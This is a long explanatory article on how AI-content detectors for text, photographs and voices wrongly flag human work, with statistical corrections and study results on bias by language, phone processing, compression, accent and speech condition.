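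Pangram's commercial detector did far better. Pangram 4 flagged two of a random 20,100 control pages, even with "mixed" counted as a flag. The open model had flagged 1,593 of the same pages, and Pangram 4 found no AI writing in any of those. The result fits the company's claimed false positive rate of 0.0041 percent, which would produce about one flag here. But Pangram gave the team free use of the detector, and old web pages are easier material than private essays in one respect, because they are public and the company may have trained on some of them.

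The open Pangram model and Binoculars made independent mistakes on human text, unlike the seven detectors in the TOEFL study. Both flagged 5,278 of 1.77 million control pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. But independent mistakes are useful only if both detectors can also recognize AI text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that Binoculars flagged AI-written web pages hardly more often than human ones, so its agreement with the Pangram model would add almost no evidence.

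### Correcting a count of flagged pages

A detector with known error rates can still produce a good estimate of how common AI text is. The flagged share consists of AI pages that the detector catches and human pages that it wrongly flags:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false positive rate.

Solving this for the true share gives a standard formula called the Rogan–Gladen correction:

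true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

Visokay and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 72.5 percent for the open Pangram model on fully AI-generated English text, excluding benchmarks that overlapped with its training data. If the model flags 25 percent of 10,000 English-only pages, the estimated true share of AI-generated pages is (0.25 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045), or 30.1 percent. The pages would then divide as follows.

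| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pages | 2,186 | 829 | 3,015 |
| Human pages | 314 | 6,671 | 6,985 |
| Total | 2,500 | 7,500 | 10,000 |

In this example, the detector misses more AI pages than it wrongly flags human pages, so the corrected share of AI pages is higher than the flagged share.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. An analyst who trusted the 1 percent target would get 33.6 percent instead of 30.1. The problem is worse for bilingual pages. If the detector flagged 25 percent of them, the formula would give a true share of −8 percent, because the flagged share is below the false positive rate of 28.5 percent. If it flagged 35 percent, the formula would give 15 percent, or 21 percent if the false positive rate were 25 percent.

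Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this method. Their statistical model allows false positive rates to vary by language, page length, type of site and position in the web's link network, and it includes the uncertainty about each rate in the final estimate. They estimate that 24 percent of eligible pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026 (95 percent interval, 22.9 to 24.4 percent). For English-only pages the estimate is 32.8 percent.

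The estimate of 17.0 percent for pages with no English is less certain. It assumes that the detector catches 36.3 percent of AI text, a rate measured on text from 2023-era generators in a handful of languages. But 55.5 percent of the non-English pages in the sample are in languages that appear in none of the validation sets. If the detector catches more than 36.3 percent of the AI text, the true share is below 17.0 percent.

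The correction estimates that about 314 of the 2,500 flagged pages in the example were written by people, but it doesn't identify which ones, so it can't clear any particular author. Applied to a single flagged page, where the flagged share is 100 percent, the formula gives a true share of 140 percent, which is meaningless.

The strength of a flag as evidence about one page depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the detector's sensitivity divided by its false positive rate. For an average English-only page, this is 72.5 divided by 4.5, or about 16. Assuming the same sensitivity, it would be 33 for an .edu page and only 2.5 for a bilingual page. On a site whose template sets off the detector, it would be close to 1.

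### Text that a person wrote and a machine polished

So far, a false positive has meant a flag on text that no machine wrote or edited. That definition is not enough when someone writes a text and asks a chatbot to improve the wording.

In August 2026, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues published *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. They took 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013–2015 and half from 2023–2025. For the light edit, they gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only the abstract and asked it to improve the prose, make it sound more human, and make at least some changes. They also had Gemini write a new abstract from the article's text. They then ran the results through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to evade detectors. For the 306 older papers, the table shows the percentage of each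 version that the detectors flagged.

| Version, papers from 2013–2015 | Pangram 3.2 | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Light edit by Gemini | 64.4 | 37.6 |
| New abstract by Gemini | 97.4 | 84.3 |
| All Gemini versions after humanizing | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Whether these figures show a failure depends on the school's rule. If the school bans all use of AI, the flags on lightly edited abstracts are correct, and a flag is strong evidence because neither detector flagged any untouched original. If it allows students to polish their own writing with AI, the likelihood ratio has to compare the new abstracts with the lightly edited ones. That ratio is only 1.5 for Pangram and 2.2 for GPTZero, so a flag is weak evidence that a student broke the rule.

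Karr and colleagues describe their light edit as a stand-in for the help that guidelines permit. That description is generous, because their prompt invited rewriting and they acknowledge that the edits went beyond grammar. A student who accepts only a few comma corrections may face a much lower risk of being flagged.

GPTZero's makers could reply that their detector is supposed to notice polishing and has a separate label for it. In its training data, a text counts as polished only if the amount of changed wording falls between two limits, so a few corrected typos don't qualify. The label would help a school that allows polishing if the detector assigns it accurately and teachers look at it as well as the overall score.

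The humanizer results are harder to defend, because GPTZero trains on text from humanizer services yet flagged only 4 percent of the humanized versions. An honest student who used Gemini to polish an abstract would have been much more likely to be flagged than one who had Gemini write the whole abstract and then paid to disguise it.

Pangram flagged 26.6 percent of the original theology abstracts from 2023–2025 and 2.1 percent of the chemistry ones. Greater use of AI by recent authors is a likelier explanation than a bias against the humanities, unless their own writing has changed a great deal. Karr and colleagues link high scores to long words and academic vocabulary, which would imply such a bias, but neither detector flagged any of the 152 theology and political science abstracts from 2013–2015. If Pangram flagged a quarter of ordinary prose in those fields, it would have flagged about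 38 of them.

### Writers who dispute a flag

In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review within days of announcing it. A journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of the story as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues wrote that nobody had reached a conclusive finding. A detector's low average false positive rate makes the accusation more plausible but can't prove it, because the benchmarks used to measure that rate may contain few literary stories by African writers.

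At the end of that month, NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) described the case of Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience. A prospective client emailed her that several detectors had flagged her writing sample. McGraw said she had written all of it herself. The client told NPR that she had screened the sample but hired someone else because of experience and fit. The story does not name the detectors, so it is not evidence against Pangram in particular.

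Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told NPR by email that its detector can make mistakes, particularly on short texts. Other companies have found the same, but this doesn't help a writer whose flagged text is long. NPR also cited a June study in which Pangram was the most accurate of four detectors and found AI in 37 of 40 papers that mixed human and machine writing. That result measures sensitivity, so it doesn't show how often Pangram flags human writing as AI.

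Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, doesn't screen submissions with detectors but thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation," he said. A quiet rejection spares the writer's reputation, but a writer whom a detector misjudged may never find out, and a company that learns from disputes won't hear about the mistake. McGraw could object only because her client had told her about the flag.

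McGraw now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas to make her writing look more human. She could test the detector that flagged her on her own unpublished drafts from before ChatGPT. If it flagged 20 of 50, a flag on her new work would mean very little. If it flagged none, the flag would be substantial evidence against her, and she would need other evidence, such as the document's revision history, to show that she wrote the work.

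## Real photographs flagged as generated

Detectors can misjudge real photographs, as they can essays, because their makers had a different kind of genuine example in mind. One early image detector used Benford's law, the rule about first digits that gave false alarms on precinct vote counts. Photographs fit the law much better than precinct counts do, but compression can disrupt the fit.

### First digits in photographs

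A grayscale photograph is a grid of brightness values from 0 to 255. These values rarely follow Benford's law, according to *Benford's law* (2021), a paper about images that attackers have altered to fool AI models. If every value from 1 to 255 were equally common, 44 percent would start with 1, compared with 30.1 percent under the law. A program therefore has to transform the picture first:

1. It cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.
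2. It applies the *discrete cosine transform* to each block, which replaces the 64 brightness values with 64 *frequency coefficients*. One coefficient gives the block's average brightness. Each of the others measures how strongly the block contains a particular pattern of ripples, from broad to fine.
3. It divides each coefficient by a fixed step and rounds the result, as the JPEG format does when it compresses a picture. With a step of 5, a coefficient of 187 becomes 37.
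4. It takes the first digit, here 3, and counts how often each digit occurs across all the blocks.

Neighboring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so most coefficients are small. A few are large, mainly at the edges of objects, and the number of coefficients falls off roughly exponentially with size. The sizes therefore have the wide, smooth spread that the law requires. If they followed an exponential curve with an average of 10, for example, 33.0 percent would start with 1 and 4.9 percent with 9, which is close to the law's proportions.

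Bonettini, Bestagini and colleagues (2020) built a detector on this regularity in *On the use of Benford's law to detect GAN-generated images*. The leading image generators of the time were *generative adversarial networks*, or GANs, which build a picture by passing it through many small filters. The researchers expected these filters to give the coefficients different statistics from those of a natural scene.

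Their program allowed for some variation among real photographs. It fitted a more flexible version of the law to each picture,

p(d) = β log_b(1 + 1/(γ + d^δ)),

where b is the number base and the program chooses β, γ and δ to suit the picture. With b = 10, β = 1, γ = 0 and δ = 1, this is the ordinary law. The program then measured the remaining misfit in three ways, for up to four number bases, nine frequencies and five rounding steps. It passed the results, as many as 540 numbers per picture, to a classifier that had learned from examples how real and generated pictures differ. The detector therefore began with a mathematical law but ended with a learned boundary.

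Bonettini and colleagues assembled more than 200,000 generated images. On 15 collections of scenes and objects, their detector averaged 99.8 percent accuracy, even though they left each collection out of the training data when testing on it. That figure is somewhat inflated because they reported the best result among 675 settings, but 50 measurements per picture were enough to exceed 97 percent. On faces, accuracy averaged 88 percent and fell to between 73 and 77 percent for StyleGAN2, the newest generator they tried.

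The detector's more serious weakness was JPEG recompression. Websites compress most of the pictures people upload, and a second round of compression changes the coefficients whose digits the program counts. When the researchers recompressed both real and generated images, the detector's accuracy fell to nearly that of random guessing. Retraining it on recompressed images brought accuracy back above 80 percent, but the results varied by image generator. Accuracy exceeded 99 percent on every collection from ProGAN, but exceeded 70 percent on only a couple of the collections from CycleGAN.

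Bonettini and colleagues report only accuracy and do not separate false positives from misses, so readers cannot tell from these results how many real photographs the detector would flag. If half the pictures in a test are real, a detector that flags everything and one that flags nothing both score 50 percent, although only the first flags real photographs.

Other evidence suggests that a test based only on distance from Benford's law would tend to flag real close-ups and misty landscapes. In *On the detection of anomalous or out-of-distribution data in vision models*, O'Mahony, O'Sullivan and Nikolov (2024) measured how far 50,000 photographs departed from the law before and after artificial damage. Blur, fog and low contrast typically increased the departure, while mild noise did not. The paper also cites earlier work showing that pictures of a small part of a scene fit the law poorly.

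### Upsampling, learned features and reconstruction

Later detectors look for other traces, which von Stryk and Keuper group by type in their study of smartphone photographs.

Some detectors look for signs of *upsampling*, the step-by-step enlargement of a small grid of numbers that many generators use to make an image. The simplest way to enlarge the row 10, 20, 30 is to repeat each value, giving 10, 10, 20, 20, 30, 30. The differences between neighbors are then 0, 10, 0, 10, 0, a regular pattern that a camera would be unlikely to produce. In practice, generators smooth the result with learned filters, but traces can survive in the finest detail. *CO-SPY* (2025) compared 500 real and 500 generated images and found abnormal patterns in the high frequencies of the generated ones. JPEG compression removed much of the difference.

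Other detectors rely on *learned features*. UnivFD, for example, turns an image into a list of numbers using CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. It then draws a simple boundary between the lists for real and generated images.

Another group of detectors measures *reconstruction error*, which is how much an image changes when it passes through an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks that compress and restore images. Most current generators compose a picture in compressed form and then expand it with an autoencoder's second half, the decoder. Such a picture comes back almost unchanged from the same autoencoder. A photograph usually loses more detail because the decoder didn't produce it. A detector called AEROBLADE runs this test with several autoencoders and treats a small change as a sign of AI.

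An autoencoder also reconstructs a slightly soft photograph well, because the photograph has little fine detail to lose. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) tested AEROBLADE on mildly blurred real photographs, using a threshold meant to flag 5 percent of real images. AEROBLADE flagged 48 percent of the blurred photographs in one benchmark, and 23 and 25 percent in two others.

Pandey also found a partial remedy, which was to add blurred photographs labeled "real" when training a new detector on real photographs and their autoencoder copies. In one version of the detector, this cut false alarms on degraded photographs from 39.9 to 4.0 percent but lowered sensitivity by 8.6 percentage points. That is a good trade for most uses, but the remedy works only for kinds of damage that the developer thinks to include.

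Some detectors flag real photographs that have been passed through an autoencoder, even though no new content was generated. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) found that one detector flagged 91 percent of these copies. Classifiers that Pandey had trained on ordinary generated images flagged only 15 to 25 percent of such copies. The copies look the same as the originals to a viewer, so flagging one is correct only if the aim is to identify which software has processed the file.

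### Phones that compute pictures

All these detectors assume that a camera leaves no such traces. In *Deepfakes*, a position paper accepted for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Keuper and Keuper (2025) argue that this assumption is out of date. More than 90 percent of photographs now come from phones, whose small lenses and sensors gather little light. To compensate, a phone typically combines several frames, sometimes from several lenses, into one picture. It also removes noise and sharpens detail, increasingly with neural networks related to those in image generators. Real photographs may therefore carry the traces that detectors treat as signs of AI.

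Researchers have mostly trained and tested detectors on older pictures. Of the 15 collections that Keuper and Keuper surveyed, eight took real images from ImageNet (2009) and seven from LSUN (2015). A photograph from a new phone may therefore differ from every real image in a detector's training data.

Keuper and Keuper ran six detectors on 1,000 iPhone pictures from a large web collection and on a few dozen RAW files they took with an iPhone 13 mini and an iPhone 15 Pro. Photographers use the RAW format when they want to edit a picture before compressing it. The table shows false positive rates, in percent, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures for real images.

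| Detector | Standard benchmark photos | iPhone photos from the web | iPhone RAW files |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Fusing | 2 | 0 | 33 |
| GRAM | 33 | 8 | 13 |
| DCT | 25 | 12 | 50 |
| LGrad | 26 | 26 | 73 |
| DIRE | – | 100 | 100 |

DIRE flagged all of the web pictures. The other detectors flagged few of them, but each flagged more of the RAW files. Keuper and Keuper also photographed the same scenes in good and poor light, since phones process dark scenes more heavily. The DCT detector flagged none of the well-lit pictures and half of the dark ones.

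These results are weaker evidence than they look. The same change of light reduced false alarms for two other detectors, from 11 percent to none for CNNSpot and from 78 to 60 percent for LGrad. The RAW files also lacked the JPEG compression that every real photograph in the surveyed collections had undergone, so the test cannot separate the effect of phone processing from that of missing compression. Keuper and Keuper call their experiments a proof of concept and ask for a full-scale study.

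### Twelve detectors and 9,115 phone photographs

In September 2026, Janis Keuper and Achim von Stryk published a larger study of 935,399 pictures from the web collection LAION-5B. They kept high-resolution images whose metadata named a phone as the camera, and discarded about 100,000 screenshots, logos, documents and other items that were not photographs. The collection dates from 2022, before generated photographs were common online, so it serves fairly well as control data, though a few of the pictures may be edited images that kept their original metadata.

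The researchers tested 11 detectors on 9,115 photographs and a twelfth, DIRE, on only 738 because it was so slow. They used each detector as released but set its threshold themselves, choosing the score at which the share of real images flagged equaled the share of generated images missed on a mixed set of both.

They did this once with images from ProGAN, a GAN published in 2018, and once with newer images from a detection contest. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contest's collection draws on 42 generators released between 2022 and 2026. The table shows the percentage of phone photographs each detector flagged at each threshold.

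| Detector | Main signal | Threshold from ProGAN images | Threshold from modern images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNDetection | Upsampling traces | 10.5 | 17.4 |
| UnivFD | Learned features | 0.2 | 39.1 |
| CLIP-RB | Learned features | 6.1 | 42.9 |
| AEROBLADE | Reconstruction error | 94.6 | 51.5 |
| RIGID | Change after adding noise | 97.9 | 58.2 |
| NPR | Upsampling traces | 46.6 | 60.2 |
| Tiny-LaDeDa | Upsampling traces | 38.4 | 62.8 |
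| RIGID with DINOv3 | Change after adding noise | 97.7 | 63.3 |
| DIRE | Reconstruction error | 79.7 | 79.7 |
| AIDE | Frequencies and learned features | 44.6 | 83.1 |
| IAPL | Learned features | 2.1 | 89.3 |
| Effort | Learned features | 3.6 | 91.3 |

With thresholds fitted to modern images, the detectors flagged 17 to 91 percent of real photographs as generated. Changing the threshold alone raised UnivFD's false positive rate from 0.2 to 39.1 percent, and raised those of IAPL and Effort by more than 85 percentage points each.

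### Why the old thresholds looked safe

An example with invented scores shows how lowering a detector's threshold can get real photographs flagged. Suppose a detector scores ProGAN images at about 0.9 and real photographs at about 0.05. A threshold of 0.4 separates them almost perfectly. If the detector scores images from newer generators at only about 0.06, that threshold misses nearly all of them. To catch even half, the operator has to lower it to about 0.06, and a large share of real photographs may then score above it too.

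At its old threshold, UnivFD had a low false positive rate, but this was of little use because it detected essentially none of the modern generated images.

The high rates in the last column are partly due to von Stryk and Keuper's rule, which sets each detector's threshold where its two error rates are equal. A detector that cannot separate real from generated images at all reaches equal error rates only when it flags half of the real ones. None of the 12 detectors did much better than chance on the contest images, so this rule was bound to make them flag many real pictures. If UnivFD's scores followed normal curves, it would have flagged about 43 percent of the contest's real images. It flagged 39.1 percent of phone photographs, so phones posed no special problem for it. For Effort, the same calculation gives about 53 percent, but it flagged 91.3 percent of phone photographs.

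A stricter threshold would reduce false accusations, but these detectors would then miss most modern generated images. When Von Stryk and Keuper set the thresholds to flag only 5 percent of the contest's real images, the best detector, IAPL, caught 13.5 percent of the generated ones. A generated image was therefore 2.7 times as likely to be flagged as a real one. If one image in ten were generated, a flag would raise the probability that an image was generated from 10 percent to only 23 percent.

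The threshold also explains why Keuper and Keuper got milder results with web pictures. CNNSpot, also called CNNDetection, flagged 1 percent of the web iPhone pictures at its normal threshold and 17.4 percent of the larger sample at the modern threshold.

### Heavier processing and newer phones

The position paper implies that phones with more neural processing should trigger more false alarms. Von Stryk and Keuper tested this by sorting phone models into groups with no, light or heavy neural processing, according to the manufacturers' descriptions. Comparing the heavy group with the group that had none, they found:

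- more false alarms from heavily processed phones for two detectors,
- fewer false alarms from those phones for four detectors, and
- no significant difference for the other six.

The biggest differences went against the prediction. Tiny-LaDeDa flagged heavily processed photographs 49 percentage points less often than unprocessed ones, and AIDE flagged them 39 points less often. The researchers suggest that these detectors mistake sensor noise for a trace of AI, and that newer phones remove this noise. Poor light made little difference to ten detectors, whose false positive rates varied by less than 8 points between lighting conditions, but AIDE's rate was 25 points higher in very low light.

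This does not settle the question for current phones. Every phone in the heavy group came out between 2018 and 2020. Their processing mainly combined frames to reduce noise and did not invent texture, as current phones may. Only 212 pictures, 0.03 percent of those whose phone had a known release date, came from models released in 2021 or later. The study shows that detectors often flag real phone photographs, but it gives little support to the claim that neural processing is the reason. The result is more credible because one of the position paper's authors reported it.

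### Compression

Compressing a picture can erase the traces that a generator leaves, and it adds marks that a detector may have learned to associate with real or generated pictures.

Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) showed the second effect in *BIAS-ID* by training three copies of one detector on the same 800 photographs and 800 generated images, changing only which images were JPEG-compressed. They then compressed new test images to varying degrees and measured the average change in score, on a scale from 0 (real) to 1 (generated).

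| Compressed images in training | Change for real photographs | Change for generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds, at random | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Only the real photographs | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Only the generated images | +0.62 | +0.25 |

The detector trained on data where only generated images were compressed treated compression as a sign of AI. After the average change, a real photograph that first scored 0.2 would score about 0.8. The detector trained on data where only real photographs were compressed treated compression as a sign that a photograph was real. Compression lowered its scores for real photographs by an average of 0.49, so the uncompressed originals must have scored at least 0.49 on average. A professional who submitted an uncompressed file would have been at high risk of a false accusation, while the same photograph might have passed after being compressed by a messaging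 app.

Researchers can build this bias into a detector without noticing. GenImage, a widely used benchmark, stores its real pictures as JPEGs and its generated ones as lossless PNGs. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that heavy compression seemed to improve a reconstruction detector's performance on GenImage, and attributes this to the difference in formats.

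In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) combined three detectors and tested the combined system on 1,000 real faces and 1,000 generated by a GAN. It wrongly flagged 66 real faces as generated and missed 40 generated ones. The misclassified images were more compressed than the rest, with a median of 0.26 bytes per pixel against 0.36.

Singh and colleagues then found that all the real photographs they examined had one set of JPEG settings and all the generated faces had another. The real photographs were also more compressed. Since they made up 62 percent of the errors but only half of the test, the errors would look more compressed than average even if compression had no effect on the detectors. The researchers acknowledge that this bias limits what they can conclude, and that they have not yet repeated the test with both groups compressed in the same way.

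A larger benchmark gives firmer evidence that processing causes detectors to flag real photographs as generated. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, tested 35 detectors on images before and after applying random combinations of compression, blur, noise, color changes and other alterations. Even mild processing sharply reduced performance, and much of the loss came from additional false positives. They altered real and generated images in the same way, so this result does not depend on a difference in file formats.

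### Newer detectors

A fair objection to the smartphone study is that it used published research models, some of them several years old. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) compared newer detectors on photographs from eight benchmarks. The table shows four of them, with false positive rates in percent.

| Detector | Lowest benchmark | Highest benchmark | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniAID | 0.2 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
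| B-Free | 0.3 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
| CO-SPY | 2.5 | 42.8 | 20.1 |
| Effort | 13.6 | 97.8 | 42.1 |

Effort did badly here, as it did on phone photographs, but OmniAID and B-Free flagged fewer than one real photograph in ten on every benchmark. That is a large improvement, though on a platform with few generated pictures, most flags could still be wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 uploads are generated and OmniAID catches 90 of them. At its average false positive rate, it would also flag 388 of the 9,900 real photographs, so about four in five of its flags would be wrong.

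The contest that supplied the modern thresholds is another reason for optimism. Its top teams trained on images they had deliberately blurred, compressed and distorted, which should make their detectors less sensitive to ordinary processing. But the organizers ranked entries by how well their scores separated real from generated images, which requires no threshold, so the ranking does not measure how many real photographs the winners would flag in use.

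Test collections can also mislead for reasons unrelated to generators. Pandey found that every real image in Chameleon, a benchmark meant to resemble pictures from the open web, is 500 pixels wide, while only one of its 11,170 generated images is. A detector that labeled images real only if they were 500 pixels wide would score almost perfectly on Chameleon, but it would flag nearly every photograph straight from a phone.

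### What counts as a real photograph

Von Stryk and Keuper count a picture as real if a camera captured a physical scene, however heavily the phone processed it. That definition works for most pictures but is harder to apply to the output of some phone software. Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues (2026) explain in *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* that AI-based zoom and low-light features can invent detail. In one of their examples, the zoom software turns the letters R and M on a distant license plate into A and N. Masud and colleagues, most of whom work or have worked at Samsung, say the changes are usually harmless, such as sharper edges.

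A detector that flagged that picture would correctly identify the letters as generated but wrongly suggest that the photographer had faked it. Keuper and Keuper therefore want a definition based on whether an alteration changes the picture's meaning, though they concede that it would depend on context and be hard to agree on. They write that if nobody can find a consistent definition, detection may be the wrong goal, and signatures or watermarks that record a picture's origin could replace it. Singh and colleagues point out that such records exist only where the maker cooperates, and that a screenshot can remove them.

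A record made by the camera could help a falsely accused photographer. Masud and colleagues propose that phones store about 180 kilobytes of extra data with each AI-enhanced picture, from which a program can closely reconstruct the unenhanced version. The owner of the license-plate photograph could then show what the camera had captured before the zoom software changed it. Masud and colleagues leave protecting that data from tampering to others.

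## Real voices flagged as synthetic

A phone call may go through noise reduction, volume control and compression before anyone hears it, and each step can leave traces that resemble those of a speech generator. A detector can flag a real voice as synthetic because either the voice or the recording differs from those in its training data. Few studies separate these causes.

### From a recording to a score

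These detectors typically receive a recording as 16,000 measurements of sound pressure per second. Older designs split the recording into windows of 20 to 30 milliseconds and measure the energy at different frequencies in each. One of them, LFCC-GMM, reduces every window to 60 numbers. It fits one statistical model to genuine speech and another to synthetic speech, then classifies a new recording by which model gives it the higher probability. Other detectors classify a spectrogram, a picture of how the frequencies change over time.

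The strongest research detectors build on a large network that has already learned general patterns from unlabeled speech. Wav2Vec2-AASIST, a common point of comparison, uses a network trained on 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages, according to *AUDDT* (Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025). The detector's developers then adjusted it using clips labeled genuine or synthetic from ASVspoof 2019, a public competition whose training set has 25,380 clips, only 2,580 of them genuine.

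Developers usually report a detector's *equal error rate*, or EER, the error rate at the threshold where it wrongly flags the same share of genuine clips as it misses of synthetic ones. Von Stryk and Keuper set their thresholds for phone photographs by the same rule. On the ASVspoof 2019 test, Wav2Vec2-AASIST has an EER of 0.23 percent, or about 17 wrong flags among 7,355 genuine clips. But researchers find a new threshold for each test set, using the correct answers. A bank or newsroom has to choose its threshold in advance, so its false positive rate can be far higher than the EER.

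### Whose voices the training sets contain

ASVspoof 2019 contains 107 speakers, 46 men and 61 women. Its genuine speech comes from VCTK, a collection of English sentences read aloud in clean recording conditions. ASVspoof 5, from 2024, has 1,922 speakers.

Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets*, audited 39 such datasets. Twenty-five contain only one language, usually English or Chinese. Only 19 give speaker counts for both men and women, and data on accent, age and disability are largely missing. Many datasets also reuse the same few collections of genuine speech, so a detector that does well on several of them may have learned the quirks of one source.

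One such quirk is that genuine clips in the 2019 and 2021 ASVspoof sets tended to have longer silences than the synthetic ones. A detector that relies on this cue could flag a real speaker whose software trims pauses.

### Accent, sex and age in 900,000 recordings

Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues (2024), in *FairSSD*, ran six detectors on about 900,000 genuine English recordings from Common Voice, a collection in which volunteers record themselves. They set each detector's threshold at its equal error point on ASVspoof 2019. Four of the six flagged more than 70 percent of the recordings in every group studied, and LFCC-GMM flagged every recording. Comparing groups is of little use when a detector wrongly flags most recordings in all of them.

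Wav2Vec2-AASIST did best, so its differences between groups are the most informative. The table shows the percentage of genuine recordings from speakers in their twenties that it flagged as synthetic. At the stricter threshold, it misses 8 percent of ASVspoof's synthetic clips.

| Accent | Women, equal-error threshold | Men, equal-error threshold | Women, stricter threshold | Men, stricter threshold |
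|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian | 21.5 | 27.4 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| American | 29.3 | 27.1 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| British | 33.9 | 26.8 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| Australian | 61.5 | 21.8 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| South Asian | 73.8 | 55.1 | 27.5 | 6.8 |

South Asian speakers had the highest rates in all four columns. The Australian result is harder to attribute to accent, because the detector flagged Australian women almost three times as often as Australian men, who had the lowest rate of any male group. Volunteers record on their own equipment, and a few prolific contributors with unusual microphones could shift a whole group's rate. Yadav and colleagues drew five random samples from each group and got very similar rates, but all five came from the same pool of contributors. They report how many clips each group contained but not how many speakers.

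Most of the detectors flagged men more often than women, though the gap varied greatly. PS3DT, a spectrogram detector, flagged 81 percent of American men in their thirties and 42 percent of the women. In the same age group, Wav2Vec2-AASIST flagged 21 percent of the men and 24 percent of the women.

Yadav and colleagues also concluded that teenagers and people in their sixties fared worst. The results for Wav2Vec2-AASIST support this for teenagers, as it flagged 34 percent of the boys' recordings and 36 percent of the girls'. But it flagged only 17 percent of recordings by women in their sixties, the lowest rate for any age group.

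### Stuttering

The same study tested six detectors on 21,855 genuine podcast clips of people who stutter. On average, the detectors flagged 82 percent of the clips as synthetic. Their average EER on ASVspoof's fluent speakers was 5.3 percent. Yadav and colleagues compared the detectors' errors on the two groups and concluded that the detectors were unfair to people who stutter.

The comparison changes both the speaker and the type of recording, since podcasts differ from ASVspoof's clean read sentences. On Common Voice, the same detectors at the same thresholds flagged an average of 77 percent of fluent American women in their twenties and 81 percent of the men. The average gap almost disappears when those rates are the baseline.

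Wav2Vec2-AASIST was the exception, flagging 70 percent of the stuttering clips compared with 27 to 29 percent of the fluent ones. The difference may come from stuttering itself, which lengthens pauses and repeats sounds, or from the podcast recordings used for the stuttering clips. Fluent speakers from the same podcasts would have been a better comparison group.

### Older speakers, other languages and dysarthria

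Newer studies cover more kinds of speaker but usually report equal error rates (EERs), which do not show whether a detector wrongly flags a group's real voices or misses synthetic copies of them.

Phukan, Girish and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Age Gap*, tested synthetic speech made with neural audio codecs, programs that compress speech into a code and rebuild it. A version of the detector Wav2Vec2-AASIST had an equal error rate (EER) of 12.9 percent for English speakers aged 18 to 45 and 25.8 percent for those over 60, but the older test group had only two people.

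*SCDF* (Staněk, Srna and colleagues, 2025) used speeches by 50 people in the European Parliament, ten in each of five languages. The genuine speech all came from one institution, so recording conditions probably varied less than in Common Voice. The best detector's equal error rate was 6.0 percent for speakers aged 20 to 39 and 10.0 percent for those over 70. The researchers attribute the difference to synthetic copies of older voices escaping detection, which makes older people easier to impersonate.

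They also compared detector scores across Czech, German, English, Spanish and French. For all five detectors, scores differed significantly between languages on synthetic speech but not on genuine speech. This is some evidence against a language bias in false positives, but with 250 genuine clips per language, the test could have missed a moderate bias.

Dysarthria is a difficulty in controlling the muscles used for speech. Akhtar, Girish and Singh (2026), in *HCFD*, found that a detector trained on ordinary speech was right about only 37 percent of clips from English speakers with dysarthria and synthetic copies of those clips. This figure does not show how often the detector flags a real person with dysarthria, because the researchers copied each genuine clip with each of at least seven codecs. If the test kept those proportions, at most an eighth of its clips were genuine. Even if the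 detector had flagged every genuine clip, at least half of all the clips must have been synthetic ones that it missed.

### Microphones, noise reduction and loudness

The clearest way to isolate the effect of the recording is to keep the speaker the same. Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, using meetings recorded simultaneously by headsets and a distant microphone. They also tested other kinds of genuine speech, pairing each kind with the same output from 164 speech synthesizers. The table shows average EERs in percent for their three detectors.

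| Genuine speech | Wav2Vec-Conformer | Wav2Vec-TCM | Wav2Vec-SCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCTK sentences | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Audiobooks, clean | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Audiobooks, noisy or accented | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Meetings, headset | 11 | 14 | 7 |
| Meetings, distant microphone | 11 | 14 | 14 |
| Celebrity interviews | 22 | 15 | 12 |

Moving the microphone doubled the EER of one detector and left the other two unchanged. The difference in EER between VCTK and the interviews was larger for all three, and since the synthetic clips were the same, that difference must come from the genuine speech. A Wav2Vec-Conformer threshold set on VCTK would miss about 1 percent of synthetic clips, but on average it would flag at least 22 percent of the interviews. All three detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019, whose genuine speech also comes from VCTK. The interviews differ from VCTK in noise, pace and style, so the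 comparison does not show which matters most.

Noise reduction can have a much larger effect. Zhu and colleagues found that the detector Wav2Vec2-AASIST flagged 82 percent of genuine recordings that speech-enhancement programs had cleaned. Some of these programs rebuild the voice with the same kinds of neural network that generate synthetic speech. As with phone photographs, a flag may be a correct sign of processing even though a person spoke the words.

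The same detector was more than 90 percent accurate on a test with telephone distortion, probably because its developers had distorted some of its training clips in similar ways. That figure combines genuine and synthetic speech, so it does not show how often the detector would flag real callers as synthetic.

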